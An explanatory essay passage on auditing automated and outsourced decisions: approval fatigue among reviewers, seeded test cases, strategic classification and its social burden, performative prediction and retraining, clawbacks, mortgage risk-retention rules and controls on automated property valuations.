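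Repeated requests for approval may make reviewers even less careful. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports Kowalkiewicz's account of "approval fatigue", in which a person asked to approve an agent's actions twenty times simply starts saying yes. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that banks have a similar worry about bored staff who check models that are usually right. Both observations are plausible, but neither measures how often reviewers approve bad work.

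A company can test whether a reviewer is careless by slipping in some jobs it knows are bad. The approval rate is less informative, because a careful reviewer should approve about 98% of jobs if 98% are good. If the company slips in ten bad jobs, a reviewer who approves everything will pass all ten, while one who normally catches 80% of bad jobs has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing seven or more. Airport security tests screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

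### Setting a bar in the expectation of gaming

Audits show that people have responded to a score, but a company can also allow for their response when it sets the threshold. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and may change his features at a known cost. Jury tries to classify people by their original features, while Contestant tries to get accepted at low cost.

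Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that considers the number of books in a pupil's home when deciding whom to admit, because studies have linked that number to success at school. Parents who know about the rule can fill an attic with unread books. The school could keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because information leaks and people can learn a lot from who gets in.

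Suppose 200 families apply, one with each number of books from 0 to 199, and the suitable pupils are those whose homes had at least 100 books before anyone knew about the rule. Books cost $4 each, and each family will spend up to $200 to get a place, so it will buy up to 50. If the school requires 100 books, every family that started with at least 50 can get in. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 100 can. The school then admits exactly the suitable pupils, but a family that started with 110 books has to buy 40 more even though its child was already suitable.

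Milli and colleagues define the "social burden" as the least that a deserving applicant must spend, on average, to be accepted. Under fairly general assumptions about costs, they prove that if a school or lender gains accuracy by raising its bar against gaming, it also increases this burden. The burden also falls unequally. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher bar would burden them more even if raising a score by one point cost everyone the same.

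The calculation also depends on people responding as predicted. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants in Björkegren and colleagues' Kenyan experiment tended to change their behaviour in the right direction when they knew the formula, but by very different amounts. Without the formula, many changed it in the wrong direction. A family with 110 books that never heard about the rule would lose its place under the higher bar. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a bar gradually as people learn how to game it, and stopping short of the most accurate level if the burden is too high.

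### What retraining does

Many organisations retrain the model on the latest data instead of predicting how people will respond. Suppose the school starts with a bar of 100 and reviews it every year. It finds that nearly all the pupils with exactly 100 books do badly, because their parents bought enough books to reach the bar, so it raises the bar to 101. Families adjust, and the bar keeps rising by one book a year until it reaches 125. Just over half of the pupils with exactly 125 books are then suitable, so the school no longer has a reason, based on its data, to change the bar.

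| How the school sets the bar | Books required | Unsuitable pupils admitted | Average cost per suitable pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 100 | 50 | $0 |
| Retrains every year | 125 | 25 | $13 |
| Anticipates gaming | 150 | 0 | $51 |

In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the bar of 125 is "performatively stable", like the 10-day prediction for nursing home stays. The bar of 150 is "performatively optimal", because it makes the fewest errors after people have responded. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down if people's behaviour changes only slightly when the model does and the measure of error has a suitable shape. If these conditions aren't met, retraining may never settle. Under somewhat different conditions, any stable model is also close to the optimal one.

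A prediction can change outcomes even when nobody tries to game it. In another of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. Suppose the true chance of default is 6% plus 0.4 times the prediction. If the bank first predicts 6%, 8.4% of borrowers default. If it retrains and predicts 8.4%, the default rate rises to about 9.4%, and with further retraining it settles at 10%. An audit would then find the prediction perfectly calibrated, although the bank's pricing causes four of the ten percentage points. To discover that, the bank would have to offer a lower interest rate to some borrowers chosen at random.

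Retraining is riskier when the organisation sees outcomes only for accepted applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can then fail badly even if nobody changes their behaviour. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one group, which makes up 10% of applicants. The lender's very simple model can raise one group's estimated chance of repayment only by lowering the other's. Because everyone accepted repays, retraining pushes the accepted group's estimate towards 100% and the other group's towards zero. No later data correct the mistake, because the lender never accepts anyone from the larger group.

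In a simulation of lending, Valdrighi and colleagues got much better results by assuming the worst plausible outcome for each rejected applicant. To decide what is plausible, a lender needs to know how sharply repayment varies between similar people, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they estimated this variation from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

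### Making the provider share the loss

Audits can also change what providers do if bad work costs them money. Suppose a provider receives $40 for merging two lists. Honest work costs it $30, leaving a profit of $10, and a fake merge costs nothing. If the company delays payment and withholds it whenever it detects bad work, faking earns $40 × (1 − q) on average, where q is the chance of detection. Honest work is then more profitable only if the company detects more than 75% of fakes. A longer delay gives some faults time to come to light without an audit, for example when customers complain about receiving two letters. But it also makes honest providers wait longer for their money.

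With a clawback, the company pays immediately and takes the money back if the work turns out to be bad. This has the same effect on incentives as withholding payment, if the company can collect. If half of dishonest providers disappear with the money, faking earns an average of at least $20 even when the company detects every fake. By adding a penalty on top of the fee, the company can deter faking even if it detects few fakes. If it audits 5% of jobs and has no other way to detect fakes, the penalty must exceed $560, or 14 times the fee. A small provider might not be able to pay that unless it had left a deposit.

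The United States applied a version of this idea to lending after the financial crisis. Since December 2015, companies that turn mortgages into securities have generally had to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. For home loans, they may not sell or hedge that share for at least five years. They can keep 5% of every class of security, a first-loss share worth 5% of the total, or a combination of the two.

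In the earlier mortgage example, inquiries about a borrower cost $200 and saved a lender that kept all its loans an average of $1,000. A lender that keeps 5% of every class saves only $50, so it still has no reason to make them. With a first-loss share, the lender bears all the losses until the share is used up, so the saving is again close to $1,000. After that, further bad loans cost the lender nothing.

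Most securitised US home loans escape the requirement. The rule exempts "qualified" mortgages, for which lenders must verify the borrower's income or assets and avoid certain risky terms, but it doesn't require a minimum deposit. It also exempts securities backed by government-insured loans, and Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guarantees satisfy it while the two companies remain under government control with federal support. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that it doesn't apply to many managers of pooled corporate loans, because they buy the loans on the open market and never hold them. The exemption for qualified mortgages has a reasonable basis, since the old default models failed worst for borrowers with little documentation, but a careful loan officer might discover things that verifying income doesn't reveal.

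### Rules for automated property valuations

A newer US rule deals directly with testing. Many mortgage lenders use automated valuation models, which estimate a home's value from past sales and property records, often with a confidence score attached. Since 1 October 2025, lenders and companies that securitise mortgages have had to maintain controls over such models when they use them for certain decisions about loans on a borrower's main home. The controls must aim to:

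- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against the manipulation of data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The second and third requirements address ways an estimate can go wrong even if the model was accurate in its developer's tests. A loan officer paid for each completed loan might exaggerate a home's floor area, or order valuations from several models and submit the highest. Random testing can catch both if the tester samples the valuations the lender actually used and compares them with sale prices that were not available to the models.

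The rule understandably lets lenders design controls that suit their size, but it doesn't set a sample size, a testing schedule or a maximum error, so tests can be too small to detect many problems. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, a lender that claims 90% of its valuations are within 10% of the sale price would need about 2,400 sales to detect a five-point shortfall. That would take eight years for a lender that makes 300 loans a year. Small lenders would have to pool their results or rely on tests by the model's supplier, which has an interest in a good result. When homeowners refinance, there is no sale price to compare with the valuation.

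### When to check every case

The decision for the company with the customer lists depends on the audited delivery rate and the cost of a check. The table gives the average result per job if a check costs $8, with the usual gain of $10 and loss of $90.

| Delivery rate among jobs that pass | Pay without checking | Check every job first |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $5.00 gain | $1.50 gain |
| 92% | $2.00 gain | $1.20 gain |
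| 85% | $5.00 loss | $0.50 gain |
| 70% | $20.00 loss | $1.00 loss |

Acting on the score is best when the delivery rate is above about 91%. Between 80% and 91%, the company should check every job. Below 80%, it should stop buying the work, because even checked jobs lose money on average.

Random audits are cheaper than they look if the company does them before paying. At a delivery rate of 92%, 124 audits cost $992, but they catch about ten bad jobs that would have cost $90 each, so the net cost is about $100.

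The share of jobs to audit depends mainly on how quickly the company needs to notice a change. Suppose 100 jobs pass each day and the delivery rate suddenly falls to 70%. If the company audits 5% of jobs, it will need about 25 days to complete 124 audits and will lose about $47,000 in the meantime. If it audits 20%, it will need about six days and lose about $10,000. While the delivery rate is still 92%, the additional audits cost a net of only $12 a day.

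Checking every case makes sense when a check takes very little effort, such as having a computer verify a proof, or when a single mistake would be ruinous. At a 99% success rate, an error that costs $100,000 justifies spending up to $1,000 on each check. Checking every case is also better when an error harms someone whom a good average doesn't help, such as a patient who loses nursing care too early, or when a company has only 30 jobs a year and can't learn much from a sample.

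A mortgage lender can't check repayment in advance, but it can verify every borrower's income, approve a few applicants at random and keep enough of the risk to care about the result.
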